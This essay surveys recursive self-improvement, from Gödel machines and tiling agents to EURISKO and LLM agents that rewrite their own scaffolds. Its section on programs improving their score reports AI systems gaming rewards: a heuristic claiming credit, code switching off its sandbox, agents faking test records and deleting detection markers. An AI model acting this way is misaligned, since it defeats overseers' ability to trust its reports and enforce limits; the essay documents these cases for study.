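The sum ignores hardware, but in 1998 Yudkowsky thought that raw computing power might matter as much as the AI's design. An inefficient first version might need a hundred times the power of a human brain to reach human level. Once it became as efficient as a brain, its old level of intelligence would take up only 1% of the hardware, and it could grow into the rest. A more efficient first version might reach human level on a tenth of a brain's power, have no spare hardware, and stay at that level until better chips arrived. He thought this wait could last ten years at most. According to Yampolskiy, Hall thought an AI would do better to earn money and buy improvements than to make its own, because it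 could not compete with specialists such as Intel.

Experiments also take time. Suppose thinking and writing code take 90% of the time between one version and the next, and waiting for test results takes the other 10%. An AI that could think and write code instantly would still produce new versions only ten times as fast.

Improvements also get harder to find once the easy ones are gone, so *k* depends on two rates. If each version is twice as good at finding improvements, but the next improvement of the same size is three times as hard to find, *k* is 2/3 and the total stops at 3. If the next improvement is only one and a half times as hard to find, *k* is 4/3 and the total has no limit. Hanson and Yudkowsky later argued about such rates without measurements of them for any seed AI.

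### The Gödel machine

The sum also takes it for granted that an AI can recognise an improvement. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that adopts a rewrite only after proving that it will help. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who had constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves. It works like this:

1. A solver gets on with the machine's task, such as steering a robot. Any existing learning program will do.
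2. A proof searcher runs at the same time. It tries out short programs that write proofs about the machine. These programs can extend a proof only in approved ways, such as adding an axiom or applying a rule of logic, so an invalid step cannot get in.
3. The axioms describe the hardware, the machine's starting code, what is known about its environment, and its goal. The goal is a number called utility, normally the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life. Computing time counts as a cost.
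4. For each candidate rewrite, the searcher looks for a proof of a "target theorem": the utility of switching to the rewrite now > the utility of carrying on without it.
5. If it finds the proof in time, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

If the machine doesn't make the rewrite, it keeps searching and might find a better one later. The target theorem takes those possible later rewrites into account, so a proof of it shows that switching now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite "globally optimal", but it is the best choice only for a machine with those axioms, that goal and that searcher. A better searcher might have found a far more useful rewrite much earlier.

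Some of the proofs could be short. If the machine can make one of its subroutines run twice as fast, it doesn't need to calculate its whole future reward to show that the saving is worth the moment it takes to rewrite the code. In another of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine's fridge is empty at 8 pm and the shops close at 8.30, so it can prove that it should set off now and work out the details of the route later. The machine could even change its goal, but only if the new goal scored better by the standards of the old one. Improvement here means more reward, so if pressing a lever forever brought the most reward, the machine might delete its own proof searcher in order to press faster, even though this would make it less intelligent.

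### The cost of insisting on proof

Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof. A Gödel machine must skip a good rewrite if it cannot prove the rewrite is good, either because no proof exists or because the proof takes too long to find. Schmidhuber was not worried about missing proofs, since in that case "humans cannot do much either". But people often adopt a change because it worked in a trial. Schmidhuber's earlier success-story algorithm similarly let a program modify itself and then undid any changes that had not led to faster reward. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025, despite its name, also relies on tests instead of proofs.

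The search is extremely slow at the start. The searcher divides its time among possible proof-writing programs according to their length. If there are ten possible instructions, a program of twenty instructions gets about one step in every 10²⁰. At a billion steps a second, that is about one step every 3,000 years. Schmidhuber proves that his search is optimal up to a constant factor, but that factor can be this large. He criticises earlier methods by Leonid Levin and Marcus Hutter because their constant factors hide slowdowns of far more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰. His machine could in principle speed up the search by rewriting its searcher, but it would have to find the first proof at the original speed.

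The proofs also hold only for the machine and the world that the axioms describe. Real chips make errors, and nobody can write down everything about a street or a laboratory. Schmidhuber's axioms can therefore use probabilities and allow for a set of possible environments. If the real environment is not in the set, the machine can still make a disastrous rewrite based on a valid proof.

Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, was trying to build a Gödel machine when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, the Singularity Institute's new name that year) interviewed him for *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013). In his view, the technical problem of letting a program inspect and change itself at any moment was solved. His system, Sleight, gave a program about 50 million opportunities a second to do so. The full machine was still "ongoing work", and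 he did not know how well existing theorem provers would handle proofs about running code that included the prover itself. He was also working on a different kind of system that would grow under human supervision, because he doubted that anyone could start an "ultimate algorithm" and just wait for the singularity.

### Trusting a successor

Proofs are most attractive for the problem at the top of Yudkowsky's 2004 list, keeping a goal intact while the AI modifies itself. If each rewrite has a 99.9% chance of leaving the goal intact, the chance that the goal survives a thousand rewrites is only 37%. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied AIs that would approve the construction of successors much like themselves, with similar goals, so that the design repeats like a pattern of tiles. The obvious way to build one fails at the first generation:

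1. A parent takes an action only if its proof system, *T*, proves that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build a successor that would follow the same rule with the same *T*.
2. The successor will think of things that the parent has not, so the parent cannot list its future actions and check them one by one.
3. The parent therefore has to argue in general terms. The successor will do only what *T* proves safe, and whatever *T* proves safe is safe.
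4. *T* cannot prove the second half of that argument. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, if *T* proves "if *T* proves *S*, then *S* is true", then *T* already proves *S*. A system that could prove this for every *S* would prove every *S*, including the false ones.

People often reason as in the third step. *Vingean reflection* gives the example of the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue, who could not predict its moves but understood how it searched and had good reason to believe that its moves were aimed at winning. A parent that relies only on proofs in *T* cannot trust a copy of itself in the same way.

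The Gödel machine has this problem too. To replace its proof searcher with a slightly different one, it must show that the rewrites the new searcher later approves will be good, which requires showing that whatever the new searcher proves is true. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem still holds, because it covers only rewrites for which the machine has found a proof. But the machine may never find a proof for a new proof searcher, the kind of rewrite a seed AI most needs.

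One way out is for the successor to use a weaker proof system, which the parent's stronger system can prove reliable. But each generation is then weaker than the last, and a parent that starts with a hundred levels of strength has none left after a hundred rewrites. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle, though by their own account they "only partially addressed" the puzzles behind it. Two years later, MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced another paper on the subject, by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares. The grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy included a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar in its *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). Fallenstein and Kumar got a working theorem prover to accept a principle of the form "if this is provable, it is true". To do so, they had to assume that a certain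 enormous infinite set exists, which the prover's own axioms do not guarantee, so their method also uses a stronger system to justify trust in a weaker one.

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport built on his remark in *Understanding Trust* (2025). They say an agent trusts its later self if it does not prefer to modify that self, and they assume that an agent's reward depends only on what it does, not on how it thinks. Under this assumption, an agent that chooses its whole plan at the start has no reason to include self-modification, because some plan without it produces the same behaviour. They found this result unsatisfying because the agent makes only one choice, so there is no separate later self to trust.

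The main theorem by Demski and colleagues covers an agent that makes each decision separately and knows only the rule it will use later. It needs much stronger assumptions. A self-modification may change only one response and may not force another self-modification. The agent must also value its future best choice as accurately as if it already knew the choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes this last assumption. No self-modification can look better by more than the error in the agent's estimate, but that error must shrink to zero as the agent learns.

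Demski and colleagues have shown that an agent can trust its later self without running into Löb's theorem, but only for agents that gain nothing by rewriting themselves. These agents already choose the best action by their own standards, however much calculation that takes. A seed AI would rewrite itself because its reasoning is slow and imperfect, so the result is still a long way from covering one. Demski and colleagues call their results sketches and treat limited reasoning as the next problem to solve.

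Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, takes a more practical approach. Anyone or anything may propose a rewrite, but a small, trusted proof checker decides whether to admit it. Her example is an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) that can change its own rules. One change made a number multiply the numbers after it, so that (2 3 4) gives 24. The checker admitted this change based on a proof that existing programs would run as before. For example, (+ 1 2) still gives 3. It refused a change that would have doubled every numerical result, because no such proof exists. The rules for admission can change too, but only with the approval of a checker one level up.

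A language model can propose a change and supply the proof with it, which avoids much of the computation in Schmidhuber's blind search. However, the proofs in Amin's example show only that a change preserves what worked before, and such a change may still be useless. Schmidhuber had offered a similar relaxation, in which the > in the target theorem becomes ≥. Under that rule, a proof guarantees that a rewrite won't make things worse, but not that it will make them better.

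### Yampolskiy's grades and limits

Yampolskiy's *Analysis of Types of Self-Improving Software* divides programs that change themselves into three types, each a subset of the one before: self-modification, self-improvement and recursive self-improvement. A virus that disguises its code is only self-modifying. To count as recursively self-improving, a program must get better at improving itself.

In his longer paper, Yampolskiy adds that a true recursive improver would make larger and larger gains, which amounts to a *k* above 1, so his definition includes the disputed result. His shorter paper describes recursive self-improvement as purely theoretical, but also credits Schmidhuber with the first concrete algorithms for it. In his 1987 thesis, Schmidhuber applied genetic programming, which breeds programs, to itself in order to breed better ways of breeding programs. In 2001, a neural network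 from his former student Sepp Hochreiter learned an excellent learning algorithm, though only for quadratic functions. These count as recursive improvement if the term describes how a program changes itself, but not if it requires gains that keep growing.

Yampolskiy also collected arguments that recursive self-improvement is impossible or has limits. The boldest is a proof by contradiction:

1. Let *R* be a program that cannot solve a problem *X*.
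2. Suppose that *R* rewrites itself and the new version solves *X*.
3. The rewriting was something *R* did, so it was part of how *R* solved *X*.
4. *R* could therefore solve *X* after all, which contradicts the first step.

The argument works only if "cannot solve" means that *R* will never solve *X*, however long it runs and however it rewrites itself, which makes the conclusion true by definition. In the ordinary sense, "cannot solve" means that *R* cannot solve *X* yet, or not in a reasonable time. *R* could then solve *X* after a rewrite without contradiction, just as a child who cannot do long division can learn it later.

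A mathematically sounder result, by Matt Mahoney, is that a self-improving program gains very little information if it takes in nothing from outside. Anyone who has the first version can recreate version *n* by running the first one and stopping at the right point. The only extra information needed is the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* binary digits to write down, so the millionth version contains only about 20 binary digits more information than the first. Yampolskiy infers that the program could gain very little knowledge, but this measure ignores speed and usefulness. A program that learns chess by playing against itself may go from random moves to beating champions, yet it adds almost no information in this sense, because anyone could recompute the result from the rules and the learning procedure.

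Several of the other arguments prove less than they seem to. Physics limits computation, but Yampolskiy agrees that present machines are probably very far from those limits. Rice's theorem rules out a general test for whether an arbitrary program is intelligent, but he accepts that an AI could avoid this problem by testing programs it had designed for a purpose. He also compares self-improvement to a perpetual motion machine, but nobody has found a law that intelligence is conserved.

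His practical objections are stronger. A rewrite may make a program better at chess and worse at poker, and nobody knows how an AI could test for intelligence above its own level. Small bugs may pile up over generations until they damage the program or its tests for new versions. An AI may also have more trouble understanding itself as it grows more complex. Chalmers suggested that the abilities people most want to increase may have little to do with skill at designing software. Each of these objections is a reason to expect a lower *k*, though none sets a limit.

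### How fast, and how far

Knowing *k* would not settle whether a takeoff would be hard or soft, because the sum is over rewrites, not days. With a *k* of 1.1, fifty rewrites bring a total gain of about 1,160 times the gain from the first. That would take seven weeks at one rewrite a day, or fifty years at one a year. If each rewrite took half as long as the one before, infinitely many would, in theory, fit into twice the time of the first.

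A *k* below 1 does not settle how intelligent the AI would become either. A total gain of 10 might leave it less capable than a child or far more capable than any person, depending on where it started and how much the first gain added to its intelligence. The formula has no term for human-level intelligence, so it is compatible with both More's suspicion that AI would stall at that level and Yudkowsky's 1998 guess that it would stall earlier and then rapidly surpass it.

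Yampolskiy also left open whether an AI would improve faster as it advances, because it is more capable, or more slowly, because the easy gains are gone. He did not know how intelligent a program must be to start improving itself. He guessed roughly as intelligent as a human, but did not rule out less. If his guess is right, a seed AI loses much of its appeal to people with little money, because they would have to build an AI about as intelligent as themselves before it could take over the work.

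## Programs built to improve themselves, from EURISKO to coding agents

EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat developed at Stanford in the late 1970s and early 1980s, was far less intelligent than a person. It still rewrote some of its own rules, and a few of the new ones were about how to write rules. Since 2023, researchers have run similar experiments with language models. None of these programs is a seed AI, because people chose their goals and decided which parts they could alter. But they were working programs, and researchers could measure whether they improved.

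### Rules stored like any other concept

EURISKO grew out of AM, the program Lenat wrote for his doctorate. *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures* (1982), by Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons, reports that AM started with about a hundred concepts from set theory and about two hundred heuristics for making new ones. One heuristic took any function of two inputs and gave it the same input twice. It produced squaring from multiplication and doubling from addition. In one hour-long run, AM defined two hundred new concepts, and about half were reasonable mathematics.

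*Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) explains how AM made its best-known discovery, the prime numbers. AM found that some factorisations, though not most, were pairs. One of its heuristics was to define such an overlap as a new concept, and the numbers that belonged to this one were the primes. Another heuristic then restricted addition to primes. The sums were the even numbers, so AM proposed a version of Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

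The further AM moved from set theory, the less its heuristics helped. It wasted time on ideas such as numbers that are both odd and even, and it had no way to make new heuristics for the new subjects it reached. To fix this, Lenat made heuristics themselves a subject for the program to explore.

Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes how the program stored each concept as a record with labelled entries called slots. A set operation, a laser gun and a heuristic all had the same kind of record, so a heuristic that edited records could also edit heuristics, including itself. Each record had a "worth" between 0 and 1,000, which rose or fell with experience. For example, when simulated battles showed that heavy armour made ships immune to energy guns, the worth of energy guns fell to 100.

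Lenat gives one example of a rule change in full. It concerns a heuristic called H12:

1. EURISKO had used H12 many times. Another heuristic recommended trying to generalise anything that had often been used successfully, so EURISKO added this to its list of tasks.
2. H12 had a slot with a quick test for whether the rule might be relevant. The conditions in the test were joined by AND, which meant that all of them had to hold. A heuristic replaced AND with OR, so that one would be enough, and the result was a new rule, H12′.
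3. H12′ passed its quick test much more often than H12 had, but it was truly relevant no more often, and the test was no faster. The change had been a mistake.
4. EURISKO deleted H12′ and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented it. One said never to replace AND with OR in an "if" slot. Another said never to generalise the slot that held the quick test, and another never to change the main connective in any slot.
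5. Most of these were too sweeping, so EURISKO followed each of them only some of the time and recorded the results. It eventually kept the one about AND and OR and a variant of the one about the quick test.

This is a small piece of recursive self-improvement, because the failed edit left EURISKO slightly better at choosing edits. In another case, a heuristic worked on itself. The heuristic was to look for specialised versions of anything that was sometimes useful but sometimes slow, and it fitted that description itself. One of the versions it produced was to look for *extreme* specialisations of anything that was *usually* slow, and Lenat and his colleagues considered this new heuristic useful.

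EURISKO did much worse at improving the rest of its code. Lenat had stored its main control loop as records too, so that the program could improve it, but every attempt caused bugs. EURISKO also tried changing its ordinary code, which was written in the programming language Lisp. Lisp has two tests for equality, the fast, strict EQ and the slower EQUAL, and EURISKO went through its code replacing one with the other. Most of the changes were useless or harmful, though a few helped. Lenat compared a large program to a structure in unstable equilibrium, which almost any random push will damage.

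### Two tournaments and a circuit

EURISKO's most famous success came in the war game *Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron*, in which each player designs a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. The better-designed fleet usually wins. A ship had about fifty parameters and a fleet could have up to a hundred different ships, so there were far too many combinations for anyone to check. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand, along with a starting fleet of twenty large ships. The game's designers had concluded from their own computer analysis that this kind of fleet was the best possible.

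EURISKO altered the fleet and simulated a battle between the old and new versions. It then looked for differences that might explain the result and turned them into design rules, which guided the next alterations. The early changes were random, but patterns soon appeared in favour of more ships, smaller ships and thicker armour. The most general rule it produced was to push a parameter almost, but not quite, to its limit. The process took 1,300 hours of computing time.

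The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small missiles. Against a typical enemy fleet of twenty giant ships, the first exchange of fire left EURISKO with about 81 ships and the enemy with 15. The second left them with 70 and 11, and the fourth with 46 and one. The fleet won the national tournament in July 1981, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game. The organisers then changed the rules, and in 1982 Lenat won again with a new fleet of very fast, unarmoured ships.

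EURISKO had mostly found loopholes. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew's size to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit made no difference. Lenat thought the program's lack of common sense helped here, because human players designed fleets that would make sense in a real war. He also acknowledged that little of what it found would apply to real ships.

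It is hard to say how much of this was the program's work. After every twelve hours or so of machine time, Lenat went through the results, deleting rules he thought were wrong and rewarding those he liked. One morning he noticed a fleet that had lost everything except a tiny lifeboat, which was so agile that nothing could hit it. Lenat and colleagues recount that EURISKO had not given this much weight, and that they made sure the tournament fleet included such a ship. In the final, Lenat explained to his opponent that if the battle went badly, he could leave the lifeboat in front, repair the other ships behind it and start again, as often as necessary. The opponent surrendered without fighting.

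Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit and EURISKO 40%, and thought that neither could have won alone. The percentages are his impression, since he never ran the program unattended for comparison. In Yampolskiy's terms, most of this was indirect improvement, with a person involved every day.

The work on circuits produced results that others could test more directly. Lenat worked with James Gibbons, a Stanford engineer, and William Sutherland on chips with several layers of components, a field so new that it had no human experts. At first EURISKO combined materials and electric fields, and quickly reinvented well-known devices such as the MOSFET transistor. Lenat and his colleagues were not surprised, because these devices had short descriptions in the language they had given the program. They tried a more abstract language, but it produced designs nobody could build, so they settled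 on one that described each device as an arrangement of small blocks.

An exhaustive search in this language found little of use. When EURISKO used heuristics instead, one that favoured symmetry almost immediately produced a device that computes two logical functions, NAND and OR, at the same time. Gibbons built it in his laboratory in April 1982. This is good evidence that the program could find a useful design, but weaker evidence that it could improve itself, because people had changed the language twice and Lenat does not report that EURISKO discovered the symmetry heuristic.

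In elementary mathematics, EURISKO evaluated about a thousand new concepts in 500 hours of computing and rated 200 as interesting. Eleven were valuable new heuristics. Lenat was disappointed that none was a powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory. He suspected that mathematicians had left too little for such a program to find, or that he had organised its knowledge too rigidly.

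### Why the discoveries ran out

Lenat came to think that AM had succeeded partly by luck. AM worked by altering short pieces of Lisp that defined mathematical ideas. Lisp has close ties to mathematics, so a small change to one definition often gave another that made sense. If AM replaced "set" with "list" in its definition of a set whose members are all sets, it got a list whose members are all lists. But as AM built new concepts out of old ones, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and small changes to them rarely gave anything useful.

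Heuristics did not fit Lisp so naturally. In early versions of EURISKO, a heuristic had an "if" part and a "then" part, some of them more than a page long, and changing these almost always produced useless rules. Lenat spent years dividing them into specialised slots, and as the average piece of code shrank from sixty lines to three, the changes began to work again. Every new subject required more kinds of slot, though, and EURISKO had to define about one for every seven heuristics it found. Lenat and Brown therefore argued in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that representation has a "crucial and unique role", because a program can keep discovering things only while the form of its concepts suits their content.

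Haase, who partly rebuilt both programs at MIT, added another condition. A program will stop unless its own methods can work on what it discovers. AM's step from lists to numbers is an example. One of its heuristics converted lists of the same length into identical lists by replacing every member with the letter T. A list of five Ts could then stand for the number five, and Lenat named the new concept "Numbers". However, the heuristic could recognise only a few simple changes to lists, such as adding or reordering members, and could do nothing more with a row of Ts, so AM used it only once. In the sum from the previous section, *k* can therefore fall to zero for a particular method even after a major success.

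Even with better representation, a program that experiments in a simulation can learn only what the simulation contains. Lenat (1983), in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, gives the example of a program with a simulator based on Newton's physics. It might rediscover or restate Newton's laws, but it would never find relativity, however many experiments it ran.

These explanations are plausible, but Lenat derived them in hindsight from the same programs they explain, and he admitted that this was circular. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a "methodological failure" because nobody had run follow-up experiments to find out why it worked and why it stopped. Most researchers could not run such experiments without the code.

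### What happened to the code

Lenat did not release EURISKO. In December 1999 Yudkowsky told a mailing list that he had e-mailed Lenat at his company, Cycorp, and received no answer. A few weeks later, in *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky called EURISKO the best existing example of a seed AI. He wrote that if its source code were available, "there'd be a thousand programmers playing with it right now".

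By 2009 Yudkowsky had changed his mind. That year a programmer in Russia published a LessWrong post, *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), proposing that the site's readers write an open-source version. As far as the programmer knew, nobody had ever confirmed Lenat's results, and he wondered whether EURISKO was another Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's movements. Yudkowsky replied that he was "glad the source code isn't published". He did not think EURISKO itself was close to being dangerous, but he objected that it modified itself by whatever happened to work. He thought a safe AI would need an exact theory of its own changes, and that someone who followed EURISKO's approach far enough would end up with a powerful AI and no such theory.

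Others in the discussion thought the danger was remote. One pointed to a leading research paper from 2005 in which the test problem was a simulated monkey in a five-by-five-square playroom. Rebuilding EURISKO was not easy either. After a reader put Lenat's detailed papers online, someone spent half an hour on them and could not work out the program's main loop. In 2013 another post, *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, suggested trying to repeat EURISKO's tournament success with publicly known methods instead of rebuilding the program.

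In November 2023 a programmer who uses the name White_Flame was reading Lenat's thesis, and a search for the AM file names listed in it led to SAILDART, an archive of files from Stanford's AI laboratory. The archive held Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO, along with material for the *Traveller* game. White_Flame writes in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that the files had been behind a password until Lenat's death in August 2023. Another programmer, seveno4, has published a copy as *EURISKO*, with instructions for running it in Medley Interlisp, a modern revival of the Lisp system that Lenat used. White_Flame reports that it needed almost no changes.

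The program was real, and anyone can now read its main loop, but running it does not confirm Lenat's results. To repeat the 1981 experiment, someone would have to reconstruct the game's old rules and the decisions Lenat made each morning. A run without those decisions would be more informative, because it would show what EURISKO's 40% share of the credit amounted to.

### Language models that rewrite their scaffolds

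Language models avoid the problem that held up EURISKO. They learned from people's code, so many of their changes to a program make sense without anyone first dividing it into slots. Most experiments leave the model unchanged and let it rewrite the scaffold, the ordinary code around it that gives it tools, memory and a working procedure.

An early example is the Self-Taught Optimizer, by Eric Zelikman and colleagues (2023). They began with a short program called an improver. The improver took another program and a way to score it, prompted a language model to write several better versions, and returned the highest-scoring one. They then gave the improver its own code to improve and scored each new version by how well it improved other programs.

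With GPT-4, the strongest model tested, the improver got better over several rounds. It adopted known search methods, such as genetic algorithms, and outperformed the original on problems not used to develop it. With the weaker GPT-3.5, it got worse. The same loop can therefore compound gains or mistakes, depending on the model it uses. This fits Yampolskiy's guess that self-improvement needs a certain level of intelligence to get started. The experiment was too short to show where the gains would have ended, and the improver could not have gone beyond what GPT-4 could suggest.

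The Darwin Gödel Machine, by Jenny Zhang and colleagues (2025), applied the idea to a complete coding agent, a system that finds its way around a software project and changes the files. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The experiment then repeated these steps:

1. Choose an agent from an archive. Agents with high scores had a better chance, but weaker ones could be chosen too.
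2. Examine a record of the agent's failures and propose a change to its code.
3. Have the agent make the change to a copy of itself.
4. Test the new agent on programming problems, and add it to the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes included more precise editing tools and a procedure for trying a problem several times and picking the best attempt.

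Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with two restricted versions. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so later agents could get better at solving problems but not at modifying agents. The other kept no archive of earlier agents, so each change had to build on the latest one. Both did worse. The first comparison matters most for seed AI, because it suggests that better agents were also better at making the next ones. But agents still improved when the original agent made all the changes, so some of the gain did not depend on this.

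The language model's weights, the rules for choosing agents and the tests that scored them never changed. In Yudkowsky's 1998 terms, the agent became more efficient with the same model. A better model could help more. In the same month, May 2025, Anthropic reported that its new Claude Sonnet 4 scored 72.7% on the verified version of SWE-bench, using a simple scaffold that also had just two tools, one for running commands and one for editing. The two results are not strictly comparable, because Zhang and colleagues used fewer problems. Still, the gap suggests that much of an agent's ability lies in the model, which the Darwin Gödel Machine could not alter.

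Eighty rounds, which took about two weeks on SWE-bench, also cannot show whether the gains would have continued. A percentage score cannot rise above 100, so it would level off even if the agent kept improving. To measure *k*, researchers would need to know how much each generation improved the next one's ability to make improvements, which a bug-fixing score measures only indirectly.

Wenyi Wang and colleagues (2025), who developed the Huxley-Gödel Machine as a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, found that an agent's score is an unreliable guide to how good its descendants will be. Their system therefore rates an agent by the results of all its descendants. The finding is experimental support for Chalmers's doubt that the abilities people want from an AI are the same as skill at designing the next one.

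*Hyperagents*, by Zhang and colleagues, describes a 2026 successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine that can change more of itself. In the earlier system, people wrote the procedure that turned an agent's failures into proposals, and it stayed fixed. A hyperagent keeps this procedure in the same editable program as the part that does the work. Zhang and colleagues tested it on coding and other jobs, including reviewing scientific papers and designing rewards for robots. The program added features such as a lasting memory and a record of its own performance, and some of these changes to how it improved itself also helped in a different subject. That is closer to Yudkowsky's definition than anything EURISKO did. But people still chose the tasks and the scoring, and a laboratory had trained the underlying model in the usual way.

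### When a program improves its score instead

One of the first heuristics that EURISKO wrote, H59, soon reached a worth of 999 out of a possible 1,000. Lenat was excited but could not see what made it so valuable. After watching it closely, he found that whenever EURISKO produced a promising new conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

Lenat found this kind of thing very hard to prevent, because EURISKO's rules had access to all its code, including any safeguard he added. In the end he put a small part of the code out of their reach. Another heuristic was to delete all heuristics written by the machine, on the grounds that they were terrible. EURISKO happened to delete that one among the first, which solved the problem.

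Language models have produced similar cases. In the Self-Taught Optimizer experiments, one program exploited a flaw in the scoring code and got an accuracy well above 100%. GPT-4 also occasionally wrote improvers that switched off the sandbox, a restriction on what the code could do to the computer it ran on. Some agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine falsely claimed to have run tests, and even wrote false records of the results. Zhang and colleagues tried to have the system correct this by adding markers to the records of real tool use, so that a checking program could spot the false ones, and rewarding agents for avoiding false records. One agent got a perfect score by removing the code that printed the markers, and its false claims went undetected until people read what it had changed.

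A program can do all of this without intending to cheat. H59 was a few lines of Lisp and had no concept of credit. A search through possible changes keeps whatever raises the score, and manipulating the score is sometimes easier than improving the work. More capable programs will find more ways to do this, and people will have more trouble recognising them. Lenat found H59 because its score was suspiciously high, but a gain of a few percent on a benchmark looks the same whether or not it is genuine.

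Lenat's protected code stopped H59, and the later experiments also relied on tests that the agents were not supposed to touch. But a seed AI can rewrite all of itself. If its makers keep the scoring out of its reach, they must write a measure that remains adequate long after the AI becomes too advanced for them to check its work. If they let the AI revise the measure, they need some other way to distinguish real improvements from changes that, like H59, only raise the score.

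## How the Singularity Institute argued for money and a nonprofit form

Unlike Lenat at Stanford, Yudkowsky had no institution supporting him in January 2000. He warned in *The Plan to Singularity* that his work on the project would soon become "very part-time" unless somebody paid for it. Much of the plan therefore discusses how much a seed AI would cost, who might pay for it, and how to keep funders from taking control of it.

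### Who was to pay

Yudkowsky appealed for money by arguing that it might help researchers build AI before nanotechnology arrived. At the existing rate of progress, he expected AI in about 2020, but he thought there might be an even chance of nanotechnology by 2010 or earlier. If both guesses were right, nanotechnological weapons would arrive ten years before an AI that could protect people from them.

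Yudkowsky also proposed comparing actions by multiplying the value of each possible future by the chance that the action would lead to it, and adding up the results. In his example, one action has a 30% chance of leading to nanotechnological war and a 50% chance of leading to the Singularity. For another action, the chances are 20% and 45%. He gave no values, but if the Singularity counts as +1 and the war as −1, the first action scores 0.2 and the second 0.25, so the second is better even though it makes the Singularity less likely. He never did this arithmetic for real decisions, but he took from it the principle that the size of a change in probability matters more than the probability itself. A donor who accepts this may have good reason to fund a project that will probably fail.

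He expected most of the money to come from a few rich people. Even charities that ask the public for small gifts, he wrote, typically get 80% of their funding from a few large donors. He hoped that the Singularity would become the favourite cause of Silicon Valley's new millionaires, but he did not plan to approach them, because most had made themselves hard for strangers to reach. They would have to read about the idea and contact him. He guessed that it took at least a thousand readers to produce one useful supporter, so writing web pages was also a way to raise money.

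Foundations were easier to find, since they exist to give money away and publish what they will fund. Yudkowsky thought they might be the best source at the start. However, he called their grants "non-optimable" because a foundation usually pays for a particular project, and the charity cannot move the money to something more urgent. If no foundation would pay for Aicore, he was prepared to propose an AI that taught children mathematics, which would suit many more foundations. This was a last resort, because it would divert researchers and delay the first release.

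He rejected venture capital mainly because of the time it would take. A new company needs years of work and has a 90% chance of failure, and he thought the planet would probably be destroyed before the founders could turn to their real purpose. Investors would also want to keep the code secret, and he thought the resulting team of ten full-time developers would probably be worse than one developer and a thousand volunteers. He also doubted that any investor would accept a company whose aim was "the end of the human condition", with profit as a side effect. He did want companies alongside the institute, such as one selling technical support for the free Flare software.

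By the end of the year, the argument about volunteers no longer held, because the institute had chosen a private team over open development and ten full-time developers were close to what it wanted. The remaining objections to investors were their impatience and their interest in profit.

Yudkowsky also wanted enough money to pay people properly. He called a plan "solid" if it required about half of the effort that people are capable of, and "shoestring" if it required 90%. A shoestring project has nothing in reserve when something goes wrong, and it tends to exhaust its programmers. He therefore gave figures for seeing the work through as well as for starting it:

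| Stage | Money | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers only | Nothing | Slow, part-time work by about three people |
| Legal shell | $1,000 to $12,000 | Charity status and a board, so that the institute could accept gifts and apply for grants |
| Start | About $100,000, with $300,000 available to last three years | One developer on Flare, and Yudkowsky on Aicore |
| One or two projects | $100,000 to $1 million | At least two full-time developers and a professional-looking website |
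| Teams | About $10 million | Development teams, writers, a paid promoter, offices and perhaps a minimal start on Elisson |
| Completion | $100 million to $1 billion, or more | Elisson, research in cognitive science and large-scale publicity |

He called these figures "guesstimates" that could be wrong even in their order of magnitude, and he did not make clear whether the larger ones were yearly budgets or totals. His only comparison was with the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology charity that had spent $404,000 in 1997. This gave him a rough idea of what a small nonprofit costs to run, but not of what a seed AI would cost.

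### Keeping the decision away from the board

American law puts a board of directors in charge of a charity. In what Yudkowsky called his "nightmare scenario", the team has a working seed AI and tells the board that it is almost ready to run. The directors, funders who liked the idea but never quite believed in it, then "lose their nerve" or interfere with the design, perhaps by demanding fixed rules like Asimov's, which Yudkowsky thought unworkable.

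His first answer to who should decide how to program the AI was "Well, me, of course." His more general answer was whoever knew the most about it. He thought such a person was unlikely to do anything obviously suicidal, and that was enough for him. He did not think a clause in the charter would settle the matter, because a nervous board could do damage much earlier. For example, it might stop all AI research and work on copying human minds into computers instead. He did not want to hold all the power either, since somebody could take it from him. He even opposed a vote among committed supporters, because that would hand the power to whoever decided who could vote. He thought the deepest questions about the AI were engineering questions, which engineers should settle like any others.

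To protect the engineers, he proposed to make the institute as easy to fork as its software:

- The code would be open source, so the board could not withhold it.
- Employment contracts would let the staff leave together for another organisation without penalty.
- The institute would publish its accounts and, if he got his way, everyone's salary.
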